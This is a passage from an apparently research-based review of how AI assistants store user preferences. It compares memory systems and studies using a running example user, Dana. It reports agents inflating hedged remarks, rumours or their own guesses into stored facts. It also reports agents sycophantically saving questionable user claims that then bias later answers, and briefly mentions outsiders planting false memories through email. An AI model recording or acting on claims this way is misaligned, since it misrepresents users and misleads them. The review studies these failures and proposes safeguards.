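*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. In the study, 42 people logged their daily lives for 28 to 44 days, filled in a profile that included a description of themselves, and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Then 54 language models predicted each person's answers. The models averaged 34.8% with no information about the person and 47.2% with the full log. Adding the profile raised the score by only another 3.5 points.

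The comparison favours behaviour in two ways. The models always got the profile after the log, so the result doesn't show how well the profile would have done alone. Also, a model wrote about half of the events in the logs to express preferences that the participants had revealed in the survey. With only the real events, accuracy fell by 2 to 11 points for the four models tested.

Zhang and colleagues treated the participants' own answers as the correct ones, reasoning that a stranger cannot know someone's implicit preferences better than that person does. Their study therefore shows that behaviour helps predict what people would say if asked, but the best model using the logs was right only 55% of the time. An assistant that can guess no better than that should usually ask.

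*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that neither stated nor inferred preferences detectably helped predict how people would score an AI's answers. The data came from 1,396 people who had rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as being factual, and then scored real answers from 21 models. A general statistical model with no information about the individual correctly predicted which of two answers a person would score higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's stated priorities did not detectably improve on this, and neither did adding their taste for features such as length, inferred from their other scores. With a median of six conversations per person, there was too little behaviour to infer preferences from.

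Specific requests were more informative than broad priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they scored later ones. Adding this kind of feedback improved the predictions by only 0.13 percentage points, but no other personal information clearly helped. It may therefore be worth storing "Keep it to a paragraph" in the user's words, since a summary such as "values concision" is the kind of broad priority that predicted little.

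### Whether the line can be drawn at all

Anyone who wants to check a guess needs to know what it was based on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how AI agents keep track of evidence, warns that a memory without links to its sources becomes opaque and impossible to audit. According to *Agent Zero Memory*, the memory system Mem0 loses track of where a record came from when it updates the record, and another system, Memobase, deletes the sources.

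A sceptic could reply that the assistant has to interpret statements too. It decides which sentence matters, what the words mean and whether the user was serious, so a "stated" preference is still a guess, only with better evidence. People also express preferences in ways that fall between stating and implying. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests models on preferences ranging from explicit mentions, through rhetorical questions and metaphors, to those that emerge from a user's experiences over several conversations. A user who asks "Who on earth enjoys a hotel with no windows?" hasn't literally said that they dislike such hotels, but few people would mistake their meaning.

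Dana's four items show how much trouble this causes in practice:

| Item | What is clear | What is borderline |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm vegetarian" | She stated it, in the same word the record uses | Very little |
| "I might cut back on coffee" | She said it, and "avoids coffee" goes further | Whether a plan she is only considering is a preference yet |
| Three requests for hotels under $120 | She made the requests, and "prefers cheap hotels" is a guess | Whether the limit on the trip with no mention of her employer is a stated preference |
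| Steakhouse voucher for her brother | She bought it, and "likes steak" is a guess | Nothing about her own taste |

The vegetarian statement and the voucher are easy to classify. The coffee remark is harder because it states something, but not quite a preference. The hotel requests are harder still, because "under $120" is Dana's own stated limit for that trip but becomes a guess once the assistant applies it to her next one.

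In both borderline cases, the assistant can avoid most of the difficulty by storing what Dana said and when. "Asked for a hotel under $120 for the Leeds trip" is accurate whether a designer calls it a statement or an observation. A useful test is whether Dana could fairly reply "I never said that". She could say it of "avoids coffee", "prefers cheap hotels" and "likes steak". Some records are hard to classify, but these three, which would cause the worst errors, are clearly inferred.

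### Holding people to what they said

An assistant can reasonably hold Dana to what she has told it, but not to what it has guessed about her. If she said she was vegetarian but has since started eating meat again, and the assistant orders her a vegetarian meal on a flight, she can see how the mistake happened and may feel that she should have mentioned the change. If the assistant only inferred from some tofu recipes that she was vegetarian, the mistake is entirely its own. This difference matters more as assistants start to book and buy things as well as give advice.

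However, stated preferences can become outdated. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user who shows an interest in vegetarian recipes and later, after taking up a fitness routine, asks for high-protein meals. The assistant shouldn't hold the user to the earlier interest, and a merged profile that a model keeps rewriting may reflect the change sooner than a list of old quotations. But the later request doesn't show that the user has started eating meat, since many high-protein meals are vegetarian. An assistant that has kept the earlier conversation with its date can suggest lentils or ask whether the user still wants vegetarian meals, while one that has rewritten the profile as "follows a high-protein diet" may suggest chicken.

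### What separation costs

To keep stated and inferred preferences apart, a model has to classify each record when it saves it, and the labels take up room in the text that the assistant reads before answering. The extra structure could also make the assistant less useful. OpenAI's scores rose sharply as ChatGPT moved towards a synthesised profile. Using a merged profile, Jiang and colleagues' small model answered 55.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly and read one-sixteenth as much text as a version trained to read the full conversations, which scored 53.8%.

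Neither result shows that labels lower accuracy, because neither comparison included a synthesised memory with labels. Jiang and colleagues compared a short profile with long transcripts, and a good summary naturally takes less work to read. They also note that users can read and correct the profile, though it would not show them where a guess came from.

Labels work only if the model follows them. Lu and colleagues asked two models ten questions each about preferences that the user had withdrawn. Although the records marked the withdrawals, one model answered one question correctly and the other answered two. Separate stores protect better against some errors, because ordinary software can stop an inferred preference from overwriting a stated one, whatever the model does. But they can't make the model use either store sensibly, and every borderline item has to go in one or the other. Dana's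 $120 limit, for example, might be stored apart from the note about her employer that explains it.

For most assistants, a single store with labels is probably the best compromise, because it keeps related records together and can hold a hard-to-label item in the user's own words. A protected store is worth the extra effort for statements where a mistake could hurt someone, such as a food allergy. A merged profile can be useful as a summary of the labelled records, as long as the assistant checks those records before it spends the user's money.

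## What each memory record should contain

Each record needs nine fields: the claim, the user's exact words, the source type, links to the evidence, the dates, the scope, the status, the confidence, and any other records it depends on. Marking a record only as "stated" or "inferred" would keep "likes steak" from being mistaken for something Dana said, but it would not show that she bought the voucher for her brother or that her employer's cap explains two of her three hotel requests.

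### The error each field prevents

The **claim** is the sentence the assistant acts on. It should state only what the evidence supports and cover only one thing. If a record reads "Dana is a vegetarian who favours budget hotels", the assistant has to rewrite the part about food if Dana withdraws the part about hotels.

Each record should include the user's **exact words**, so that people can check whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning. If a model turns "I might cut back on coffee" into "avoids coffee", anyone who sees the original sentence beside the claim can spot the mistake. A short claim also loses its context. Vellum, a company that makes a personal assistant, abandoned its first memory system, which broke conversations into small facts, as "too lossy". *How Vellum Remembers* (Seth, 2026) gives the example "user is stressed about the launch", which made sense in its conversation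 but meant little on its own.

Each record needs a **source type** so that the assistant doesn't mistake a guess for something the user said. The field needs four values: stated, observed, inferred, and inferred but later confirmed. Suppose the assistant infers that Dana likes to keep hotel costs down and asks her whether that's right, and she replies "sure" while thinking about something else. Her answer is stronger evidence than a guess but weaker than a preference she volunteered. Relabelling the record as stated would hide that the assistant suggested the preference.

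Vellum's *Memory & Context* describes a working product that uses labels like these. The assistant tags each memory as told directly, observed, inferred or told by someone else, and users can see the tag in a memory inspector. It handles conflicts according to how it learned of the change. If a user says "Actually, I prefer tea now", the new memory replaces the old one, and a link preserves the history. If the assistant only infers the change, both memories can stay until repetition favours one of them. That rule could work against Dana, because people rarely repeat that they are vegetarian, while an assistant can keep noticing steak purchases for months.

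The label "told by someone else" addresses a different mistake, treating what other people write as evidence of the user's interests. When Shaikh and colleagues tested their software on people's email, it concluded from a phishing message, with fairly high confidence, that the recipient was interested in its topic. Vellum's assistant creates long-term memories only from its owner's messages, which keeps outsiders from planting false ones.

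**Links to the evidence** let a user or developer check a conclusion against the messages it came from. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that provides these links for ChatGPT histories. In one of their examples, the tool infers with 78% confidence that a user "may feel work pressure while sick". That inference links to the observation that she offered to send a client handoff that night, which links to her message.

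Each record should list the **other records** its claim is based on, so that the assistant can drop a guess when the evidence for it no longer holds. If Dana mentions that her employer paid for the third trip too, the assistant can use the list to find the guess about cheap hotels and drop it. Without the list, it might correct the record of the trip but leave the guess in place.

A record needs more than one **date**, because the assistant may learn of a change in the user's life weeks after it happens. Suppose Dana says on 10 June that she has been eating fish since early May. "Is vegetarian" stopped being true in May, but the assistant could not have known that when it suggested a meatless dinner on 20 May. With only one date, a developer looking into that suggestion could not tell whether the assistant had ignored Dana or had not yet been told.

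**Scope** keeps the assistant from applying a preference to other people and occasions. Dana's vegetarianism covers what she eats, so it shouldn't affect the dinner she orders for her brother.

**Status** prevents the assistant from acting on a preference that the user has changed or withdrawn. In a test case from Lu and colleagues, a user asked the assistant to forget their love of modernist architecture, then asked for buildings to study before a renovation. Three of the four possible answers brought up the withdrawn preference in different words. The memory still held the preference, marked as retracted, so the model could recognise and reject all three. The drawback is that the memory keeps a preference the user asked the assistant to forget.

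A **confidence** score lets the assistant act on a strong guess and ask about a weak one. The score must refer to the claim as worded. If the record says that Dana is thinking of drinking less coffee, the score can be high even when the assistant has no idea whether she will.

### Dana's records in full

Three of Dana's records concern food and drink:

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
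| Claim | Is vegetarian | Is considering cutting back on coffee | Bought a steakhouse voucher for her brother |
| Exact words | "I'm vegetarian" | "I might cut back on coffee" | "It's for my brother's birthday" |
| Source type | Stated | Stated, tentatively | Observed |
| Evidence | Recipe chat, message 4 | Sleep chat, message 9 | Gift chat, message 2, and the receipt |
| Dates | Said 3 March; start unknown | Said 18 March | Bought 6 May |
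| Scope | What Dana eats | Dana's own coffee | This gift |
| Status | Active | Active | Active |
| Confidence | High | High that she is considering it | High that she bought it |
| Rests on | No other record | No other record | No other record |

The other four concern hotels:

| Field | Record 4 | Record 5 | Record 6 | Record 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Asked for a Leeds hotel under $120 | Asked for a Chicago hotel under $120 | Asked for a Lisbon hotel under $120 | May prefer cheaper hotels when she pays herself |
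| Exact words | "Under $120, that's my company's limit" | "Work only pays $120 a night" | "Somewhere under $120 a night" | None |
| Source type | Observed | Observed | Observed | Inferred |
| Evidence | Leeds chat, message 1 | Chicago chat, message 3 | Lisbon chat, message 1 | Through record 6 |
| Dates | Asked 12 March | Asked 9 April | Asked 20 May | Inferred 20 May |
| Scope | Leeds trip | Chicago trip | Lisbon trip | Trips Dana pays for |
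| Status | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Confidence | High | High | High | Low |
| Rests on | No other record | No other record | No other record | Record 6 only, because the cap explains 4 and 5 |

Record 7 is the only guess, and it has no words of Dana's to quote.

Suppose Dana asks for somewhere to stay on her anniversary, and the assistant asks whether to keep it under $120. She replies, "No, but normally I do like to keep it cheap." The assistant can add an eighth record, "keeps hotel costs down on ordinary trips she pays for", with the source type "inferred but later confirmed". This record quotes her exact reply and lists record 7 as the guess it came from. The assistant then changes record 7's status from active to replaced.

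### General User Models

Shaikh and colleagues' General User Model (GUM) has many of these fields. It stores each observation with a source, a time and an identifier. It stores each proposition, or guess about the user, with its confidence, a score for how quickly it goes stale, links to the supporting observations, and a written explanation of how they support it.

The model writes the explanation before the proposition. In one example, the user switches between a paper they are writing and an ice cream video, and the model infers, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that they look at ice cream recipes now and then while writing. The user then sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, and the model revises the proposition to "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. That is a big jump from one more incident, but because the observations stay attached,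 a reader can see how little evidence supports the new wording. If later evidence lowers a proposition's confidence to zero, the system keeps it but leaves it out of searches by default.

In a test of the design, 18 people each fed their last 200 emails into the system and judged a sample of its propositions. They rated 76% as correct, including all those the system had assigned full confidence. Two simpler versions that couldn't look up related propositions did about as well, at 73% and 74%.

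The researchers also measured how well the confidence values matched the judgments, using the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the confidence in a proposition, *y* is 1 if the participant called it correct and 0 if not, and *n* is the number of propositions. Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, and a version that revised propositions without looking up related ones scored 0.36. Assigning 76% confidence to every proposition would have scored about 0.18, so varying the confidence by proposition helped little overall, although the highest values were reliable.

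GUM separates evidence from conclusions, but it has no category for what the user says. It records a typed sentence, a click and an incoming email all as observations. If the user rejects a suggestion, the system records "User disliked the following suggestion" and treats this like any other observation. If Dana typed "I'm vegetarian", the system would probably form a proposition with high confidence, but it could revise that proposition after later observations, as it could any guess. Dana could edit the proposition herself, but only if she knew to look for it.

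### A flat list, dated facts or a preserved log

Memory systems also differ in what they keep when they learn something new. The original Mem0, described by Chhikara and colleagues, kept a flat list of short facts and let a language model update or delete them. Mem0 dropped both operations in April 2026 and now only adds facts. *The Token Efficient Memory Algorithm*, published by Mem0, explains that overwriting "sometimes erased key information from the original fact". If Mem0 wrongly guesses that Dana likes steak, it now still keeps "is vegetarian".

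Mem0's score on LongMemEval, a test of memory over long conversations, rose from 67.8 to 94.4 with the new version, though the company also changed how the system searches. One drawback for source tracking is that Mem0 says the new version stores facts generated by the assistant "with equal weight". If the assistant tells Dana that she likes budget hotels, the system could give that remark the same weight as something she said.

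Zep, a memory service for AI agents, keeps the original messages, extracts facts from them and links the two in both directions (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025). Each fact has four dates: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep recorded it, and when Zep marked it as outdated. If a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep keeps the old fact and sets its end date to the date the new one became true. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a conference talk, adds that the system should also record which messages led it to mark a fact as no longer true.

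With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Zep answered 71.2% of LongMemEval questions correctly using about 1,600 tokens of text, compared with 60.2% when the model read the whole history of about 115,000 tokens. On questions about preferences, the score rose from 20.0% to 56.7%. The dates may account for little of this improvement, because on questions about facts that had changed, where dates should matter most, Zep gained 5 points with GPT-4o and lost 2.5 with the smaller GPT-4o mini. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it searches its memory.

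For each fact, the answering model gets only the sentence and a date range, without the source message that Zep stores. A guess such as "prefers cheap hotels (12 March to present)" would look just like something the user had stated, and the precise date might make it seem better founded. Zep's *Facts* warns that the dates "do not establish that the source content or the derived fact is true".

In May 2026, Zep added a layer of patterns drawn from many facts, including preferences (Ryan, 2026, *Observations*). The company calls these patterns "observations", although they are conclusions. Keeping them apart from individual facts helps. But according to Zep's *Observations*, nobody can edit or delete them directly because they follow the evidence, so Dana could not simply remove a wrong one.

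A system that keeps a log of the original material can derive its conclusions from that log instead of from earlier conclusions, so a bad inference need not become permanent. Vellum's current assistant partly works this way. It writes each note to a daily archive that it never changes, and a background process files the notes into pages about the user's life. But the archive holds the assistant's notes rather than the original material, so any misreading in them is preserved too. Seth's account of the redesign doesn't mention the source labels.

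### HabitusMem: beliefs written afresh from the log

HabitusMem, a system built by Lu and colleagues, keeps a log of the user's actual messages and actions. For each new request, a small language model called the writer reads the log and produces one-line records with four fields: claim, evidence, scope and status. A larger model, which the researchers did not retrain, reads the records and answers the user or carries out the task.

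In one test, a user asked for dog food without giving a brand, flavour, size or address. The memory writer supplied each missing detail as a separate record, with the numbers of the messages it came from, and noted that the user had already put a beef version in their basket. The shop had only beef in stock, so the agent ordered that. The agent succeeded in all four attempts.

Lu and colleagues justify the fields with a formula for how an assistant's belief about a user should change:

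*b*ₜ(*z*ₜ) ∝ *p*(*o*ₜ | *z*ₜ) ∫ *p*(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁) *b*ₜ₋₁(*z*ₜ₋₁) d*z*ₜ₋₁

In this formula, *z*ₜ is what the user wants at time *t*, *o*ₜ is the latest thing they said or did, and *b*ₜ is the assistant's belief. The integral carries the old belief forward, allowing for the possibility that the user has changed. The assistant then gives more weight to the possibilities that make the new evidence likely. Dana is about as likely to buy her brother a steakhouse voucher whether or not she eats meat, so the purchase should barely change the belief that she is vegetarian.

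The writer doesn't calculate any of this, and its records contain no numerical confidence scores. The cited evidence is the only indication of how well supported a claim is.

Starting afresh also took the writer about 17 seconds of computing per request on one graphics processor. The writer can also miss things in a long log, such as a later change of mind, because it reads only part of the log. On one of the two benchmarks, it read at most the first 32,000 characters.

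### How the researchers trained the writer

The training data came from PersonaMem-v2, a set of conversations with invented users built by Jiang and colleagues. The first stage trained the memory-writing model on the record format, using 1,598 memories written by a DeepSeek model. The second used 18,529 examples, each pairing a history and a request with a memory that began with the preference relevant to the request. The last stage covered four tasks: writing records from a history, revising them as new messages arrived, choosing the records needed for a question, and choosing the exact details needed for a purchase.

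HabitusMem's training examples blur the distinction between stated and inferred preferences. The researchers filled in the top record from a template that gives the evidence for every active preference as "user statement" and its scope as "always". But the invented users mostly reveal their preferences in passing, so the model that writes the records was trained to label many inferred preferences as statements. HabitusMem's results can show whether its fields help, but they are poor evidence on whether it helps to label preferences as stated or inferred.

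### What the fields added

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 PersonaMem-v2 questions and on VitaBench 2.0, a set of 771 tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. They used two answering models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from DeepSeek. To isolate the effect of the fields, they trained another writer on the same examples with the evidence, scope and status removed, so that it produced plain bullet points. The table gives scores out of 100, with Qwen first and DeepSeek second:

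| What the answering model reads | Multiple choice | Written answers | Tasks: average reward | Tasks: success in all four trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6 / 26.3 | 25.6 / 29.1 | 9.0 / 8.3 | 1.8 / 1.3 |
| Full history | 56.9 / 52.2 | 22.7 / 30.2 | 33.8 / 31.2 | 13.0 / 11.0 |
| Plain-text memory | 52.4 / 46.5 | 29.3 / 34.3 | 32.5 / 33.2 | 17.3 / 13.6 |
| HabitusMem records | 53.7 / 48.4 | 32.6 / 38.2 | 32.9 / 35.7 | 13.1 / 12.8 |

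HabitusMem beat the other short memories on multiple choice, including Mem0, which scored 47.0 and 41.2. Its fields accounted for less than half of that lead, adding 1.3 and 1.9 points over plain text. They helped more with written answers, adding 3.3 and 3.9 points.

Giving the model the full history worked better than HabitusMem on multiple choice and worse on written answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that the answer options indicate which preference to look for in the history. Users don't supply four options, so the written answers are probably the better guide to real use, although another language model scored them.

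On VitaBench with Qwen, the agent succeeded at least once in four trials on 56% of tasks when it used the fields and 49% when it used plain text. With DeepSeek, the figures were 58% and 53%. The agent succeeded in all four trials more often with plain text. Neither difference was statistically significant with DeepSeek.

The larger gap with Qwen, 17.3 against 13.1, may have little to do with the fields. When the researchers kept the fields but changed how often they trained the writer on each task, Qwen's score for succeeding on all four attempts rose from 13.4 to 21.5 with one mix of tasks and to 24.4 with another. They also trained each writer only once, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

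Choosing relevant records mattered far more than labelling them. When the writer could not see the user's request, multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 14 points with both models. An assistant looking for a hotel has little use for a record of Dana's coffee habits, even if that record is carefully labelled.

### Testing one field at a time

The benchmark scores combine the effects of all the fields, so Lu and colleagues also wrote 90 short tests that each changed one detail of a history and kept the question the same. They gave both writers' memories to Qwen, and also gave the HabitusMem records to DeepSeek.

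Recording a preference's scope gave the clearest benefit, but only with one model. In ten tests, a preference applied when the user was with their partner, but the user asked about something to do alone. Qwen answered all ten correctly with the labelled records and seven with plain text. DeepSeek got only two right, even though the records stated the condition every time.

For preferences the user had replaced, Qwen got nine out of ten right with the labels and eight without. The writer with fields also marked every withdrawn preference as withdrawn, while the plain-text writer marked none, but the answering models mostly ignored the label.

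Another ten tests involved presents. In one, a user said they had got into jasmine tea, then bought some for their sister's birthday, and later asked what to pick up for themselves. Both writers recorded every present as a present. With these labelled records, the two models got one answer right out of twenty, but the answer key counted suggesting the tea as wrong. That suggestion was reasonable, because the user had said they liked the tea. Dana's voucher would make a fairer test, because she never said she liked steak.

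## How hedged remarks and guesses become stored facts

"I might cut back on coffee" can turn into "doesn't drink coffee" without any single large mistake. An assistant may rewrite a record several times, and each version can leave out one more detail:

| Stage | What the memory holds | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's message | "I might cut back on coffee" | Nothing |
| First record | On 18 March, Dana said she is cutting back on coffee | The hedge |
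| After merging with other records | Since 18 March, Dana has been cutting back on coffee | The fact that this is only what Dana said |
| After shortening | Dana avoids coffee | The date |
| Profile | Dana sleeps badly, looks after her health and doesn't drink coffee | Any sign that the matter was ever open |

Each version stays close to the one before it, so the model that writes the profile has no reason to doubt "avoids coffee".

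Status promotion means storing a claim with more authority than the user gave it. It can happen to hedged remarks and to the assistant's own guesses. For example, an assistant might guess that Dana likes budget hotels, tell her so, and later store its own comment as a fact about her.

### How often agents promote what users tell them

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, measured how often agents do this and how it affects later answers. Their Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark (PASB) tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whatever the user thinks. In each of its 1,600 tasks, a scripted user makes a questionable claim during a five-message chat. In one task, the user argues that throwing belongings away is never the right way to deal with a cluttered room. The researchers then wipe the conversation and start a new one in which the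 agent can see only the notes it saved. The user asks three neutral questions, beginning in this case with a request for a decluttering guide for clients.

The researchers worded each of 100 claims in four ways, ranging from a passing opinion to a method for future tasks. They also varied the timing, presenting the claim all at once or in fragments between small talk. They ran the tasks on sixteen models in two open-source agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which keep their notes in files. This gave them 50,604 usable runs.

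In 38.8% of runs, the agent's notes presented the claim as a lasting preference, an established fact or a standing procedure, which Mao and colleagues count as status promotion. In 25.0%, the notes dropped the claim's attribution, such as its source or the user's uncertainty.

Both figures are shares of all runs, including those in which the agent saved nothing. A language model labeled promotion separately from the automatic check for whether the claim was in the notes, and the two sometimes disagree. When agents had agreed to remember or apply the claim, for example, the model labeled 75.2% of runs as promotion, but the check found a saved claim in only 68.6%. So although the check found the claim in 39.8% of runs on average, that is not enough to conclude that agents promoted nearly everything they saved.

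The label may also be too broad. Some scripted users asked for a method to be used in future, and an agent that saved it as a procedure could count as having promoted it, even though it did roughly what the user wanted. Dana's coffee remark is closer to the passing opinions. Agents saved those in 14.8% of runs, compared with 67.0% for procedures, so most remarks like hers would never reach the notes.

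When an opinion did reach memory, it could change dramatically. One user argued that bankruptcy can be a strategic "reset button" for a business. OpenClaw, running a mid-sized Qwen model, wrote this into the user's profile as part of their business background and philosophy. Hermes-Agent, running a smaller Qwen model on the same task, saved a single line that began "User notes:".

### What a saved claim does to later answers

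To see whether the notes affected the answers in the second chat, Mao and colleagues had another language model score each answer from 1 to 5 on four measures: whether it sided with the claim, used the claim in its reasoning, treated the claim as fact, and stretched the claim beyond its original scope. A run failed a measure if any of its three answers scored 3 or more. The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates on the four measures.

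The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. The second figure is well above zero because a model can reach the same view without a note. Saved claims also raised the failure rate on questions unrelated to the original topic, from 17.8% to 43.4%.

A good answer should not rely on any of these claims. But if Dana says she is vegetarian and a later answer relies on that, the memory is working as intended. PASB shows how strongly a saved claim can influence an answer. This influence helps when the claim is right and does harm when the agent has exaggerated it.

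Agents might also have saved the claims that were most likely to influence later answers anyway. To control for this, Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task that had the same claim, wording and follow-up questions but used different models or agent programs. The failure rate was still 28.4 percentage points higher in runs where the agent saved the claim than in runs where it didn't.

This comparison controls for differences between claims but not between agents. A model that finds a claim convincing might both save it and favour it in a fresh chat with no notes. The gap within the same pairing of model and program was 25.3 points, but each pairing ran each task only once, so the researchers could not compare saved and unsaved runs that were otherwise identical. Editing the saved notes lowered the failure rate, which is better evidence that the notes were partly responsible.

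Newer models fail much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6-Sol, and in OpenClaw it fell from 53.5% to 12.7%. GPT-6-Sol also saved claims in fewer Hermes-Agent runs, 20.0% compared with 58.9% for GPT-5.5.

A saved claim still does nearly as much damage as before, however. Mao and colleagues compared the newest models in four families with the models that came before them:

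| Models | Failure rate, claim not saved | Failure rate, claim saved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generations | 47.3% | 75.9% | 28.6 points |
| Newest generation | 16.8% | 40.8% | 24.0 points |

### Claims the user never made

Conversations with an assistant also contain claims from documents, other software and the assistant itself. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish these from what the user said. They inserted a claim, such as the name of the user's home city, into 50 simulated customer service conversations. In one version the user stated the claim, while in the other it came from another source, such as a third-party report or a suggestion by the assistant, and the user never endorsed it.

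Seven models then each wrote memories from the conversations, following seven sets of instructions. The researchers adapted most of the instructions from existing products, including Mem0 and LangMem, an open-source memory library. Testing each combination of model and instructions on 350 unendorsed claims gave 17,150 cases. The models promoted the claim in 17.8% of cases, for example by storing a third party's report as a plain fact about the user. They stored it with its source in 8.2% and left it out in 74.0%.

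Leaving out an unendorsed claim is often sensible, but it lowers the promotion rate and so hides how often stored claims lose their source. About two-thirds of the claims the models stored did. The proportion was similar when the researchers required the models to store the claim, with 83.5% of the unendorsed claims stored and 55.8% promoted. When the researchers also told the models to record who had said what and whether the user had endorsed it, promotions fell to 9.9%, and the models stored almost as many claims as before.

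The overall rate can be misleading because it includes claims the models never stored. One set of instructions, which the researchers wrote in the style of Mem0, told the models not to add provenance. LangMem's instructions told them to add a caveat to anything uncertain, reported or hypothetical. In the published counts, the models promoted 16.4% of all claims with the first set and 16.0% with LangMem's, but they stored about twice as many claims with LangMem's. Of the claims they stored, 96% lost their source with the first set and 47% with LangMem's.

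### What memory products do with a casual remark

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested the actual Mem0 and LangMem software and a simple store that keeps every message word for word. In the test, someone mentions in passing that a colleague has been promoted, and a second agent later reads the memory to decide what that colleague is allowed to do. Kwon worded the remark in five ways, and Mem0 and LangMem turned all five into confident standalone facts, while the word-for-word store did this with none of them.

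Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but none of the five contains a word such as "might" or "probably". One is an aside in a message about a broken coffee machine. The score counted a remark as transformed if the stored version no longer showed that somebody had said it. The word-for-word store was bound to score well, because it labels each message as coming from the user. The result is good evidence that these products remove the sign that somebody made the remark, but weaker evidence that they remove hedges.

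A smaller test of Zep, the service that stores dated facts alongside the original messages, did use real hedges. Across twelve invented people, Zep never turned "probably" into a flat fact, but it stored a rumour as fact for eleven of them and dropped the attribution from a claim for all twelve. Such a system could well keep Dana's "might", but it might drop "my sister says" from "My sister says I should give up coffee."

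Kwon also tried telling the extracting model to keep any hedge or attribution and never to record a tentative claim as settled. With remarks based on hearsay, the second agent's rate of wrong decisions fell from 45% to 10%. The memory still captured all five remarks, and confident statements stayed confident. However, the model still removed the hedge from some phrasings.

### A remark that used to be true

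An accurate record can also become misleading if a later correction never reaches the memory. Kwon wrote longer conversations in which someone mentions the colleague's promotion early on, before the conversation moves to other topics. In some, a later message says the promotion has been reversed. Mem0 and LangMem both recorded the correction, and the second agent made no wrong decisions in 16 requests.

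In the other four, the reversal happened in a conversation that the memory never received, and both products kept the promotion as a current fact each time. The second agent relied on it and wrongly approved 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

Mem0 and LangMem couldn't record news they hadn't received, but they could have stored the remark as something a person said on a particular day. Mem0 kept an approximate date for the promotion but also wrote that the colleague "is now" doing the new work. LangMem recorded the promotion as happening "last week", a phrase that stops being accurate within days and leaves a later reader unable to work out which week it was.

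Dana might decide in April that she likes coffee too much to cut back, and never tell the assistant. If the assistant stored "On 18 March, Dana said she might cut back on coffee", that note will still be accurate in November, and the old date gives the assistant a reason to ask whether she did. A note that she "avoids coffee" would have been wrong from the start, and she may not say anything that corrects it.

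Kwon worked alone and used small invented scenarios, so the percentages show that the problem can occur in these products but don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. Most of the tests used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for extraction, though three others produced similar records when Kwon swapped them in. The much larger experiments by Mao and Zhan make it unlikely that the problem is limited to Kwon's set-up, but they also used scripted or simulated users. Nobody has yet published a promotion rate for real people's preferences in a product they use every day.

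### Three rules for writing records

The first rule is to keep the user's wording. *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) instructs a model to use exact words from the conversation in each memory, name the speaker, list the source messages and label the memory "certain" or "speculative". The claim itself should also be tentative. "Is considering cutting back on coffee" is safer than "avoids coffee" with an "unverified" tag, because a later rewrite can easily drop the tag, and models often ignore such tags.

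Dates need similar care. *ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses ordinary software to add a calendar date beside a phrase such as "last week", keeping the original phrase, before a model sees the conversation. The model then stores each fact with whatever a reader needs to understand it, such as the reason for it, even if that came up several messages away. Ideally, the system would store Dana's remark with its connection to her trouble sleeping.

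Keeping this context doesn't have to make a memory less useful. ContextFact answered 86.5% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations, and 91.0% on LongMemEval. It beat its strongest rival by about two percentage points on each test and gave the answering model about a fifth as much text. However, neither test measures whether the system preserves hedges.

The second rule is never to upgrade a record's source type without new evidence. An inferred preference can become a confirmed one when the user confirms it, but not because a model has summarised it again. A developer can enforce this with ordinary software instead of relying on the model's judgement.

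Zhan and colleagues tested a method in which a model picked out the message that best supported each memory, and software then set the memory's authority according to who had written that message. The labels matched a second model's reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memories, and only 0.6% of the labels gave a memory too much authority. But this method gives full authority to anything the user says, so "I might cut back on coffee" would get the same label as "I'm vegetarian". It needs another label for tentative statements.

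The third rule is to derive each summary from the original messages, not from earlier summaries. In *Learning User-Aware Recall*, a second prompt has a model combine the extracted memories into longer summaries, which have a topic and some text but no field for certainty. A remark marked as speculative in the first step could lose that label in the second. ContextFact avoids this by returning to the original conversation when it builds its summary of a person or project.

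In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) stored an old answer in four memory systems and had each system retrieve it six times. Retrieval alone made almost no difference to how much of the search results the old answer took up, but when the system also wrote a new record after each retrieval, versions of the old answer took up much more. They then added a verified correction, but the old versions continued to crowd it out over 30 more searches.

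All those versions came from one source, so the extra records added no evidence. Dana's memory could likewise end up with five records about avoiding coffee, all derived from one sentence in a chat about sleep. A model that retrieved them together might treat avoiding coffee as a well-established habit. If each record links to the original message, the system can identify their shared source and count them once.

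Li and colleagues used this idea in a method that keeps only one record from each source, excludes records that a verified correction has replaced, and checks the answer against the remaining evidence. It raised one model's accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0%. Their questions had definite right answers, and questions about preferences often don't, but the same way of counting sources would work for both.

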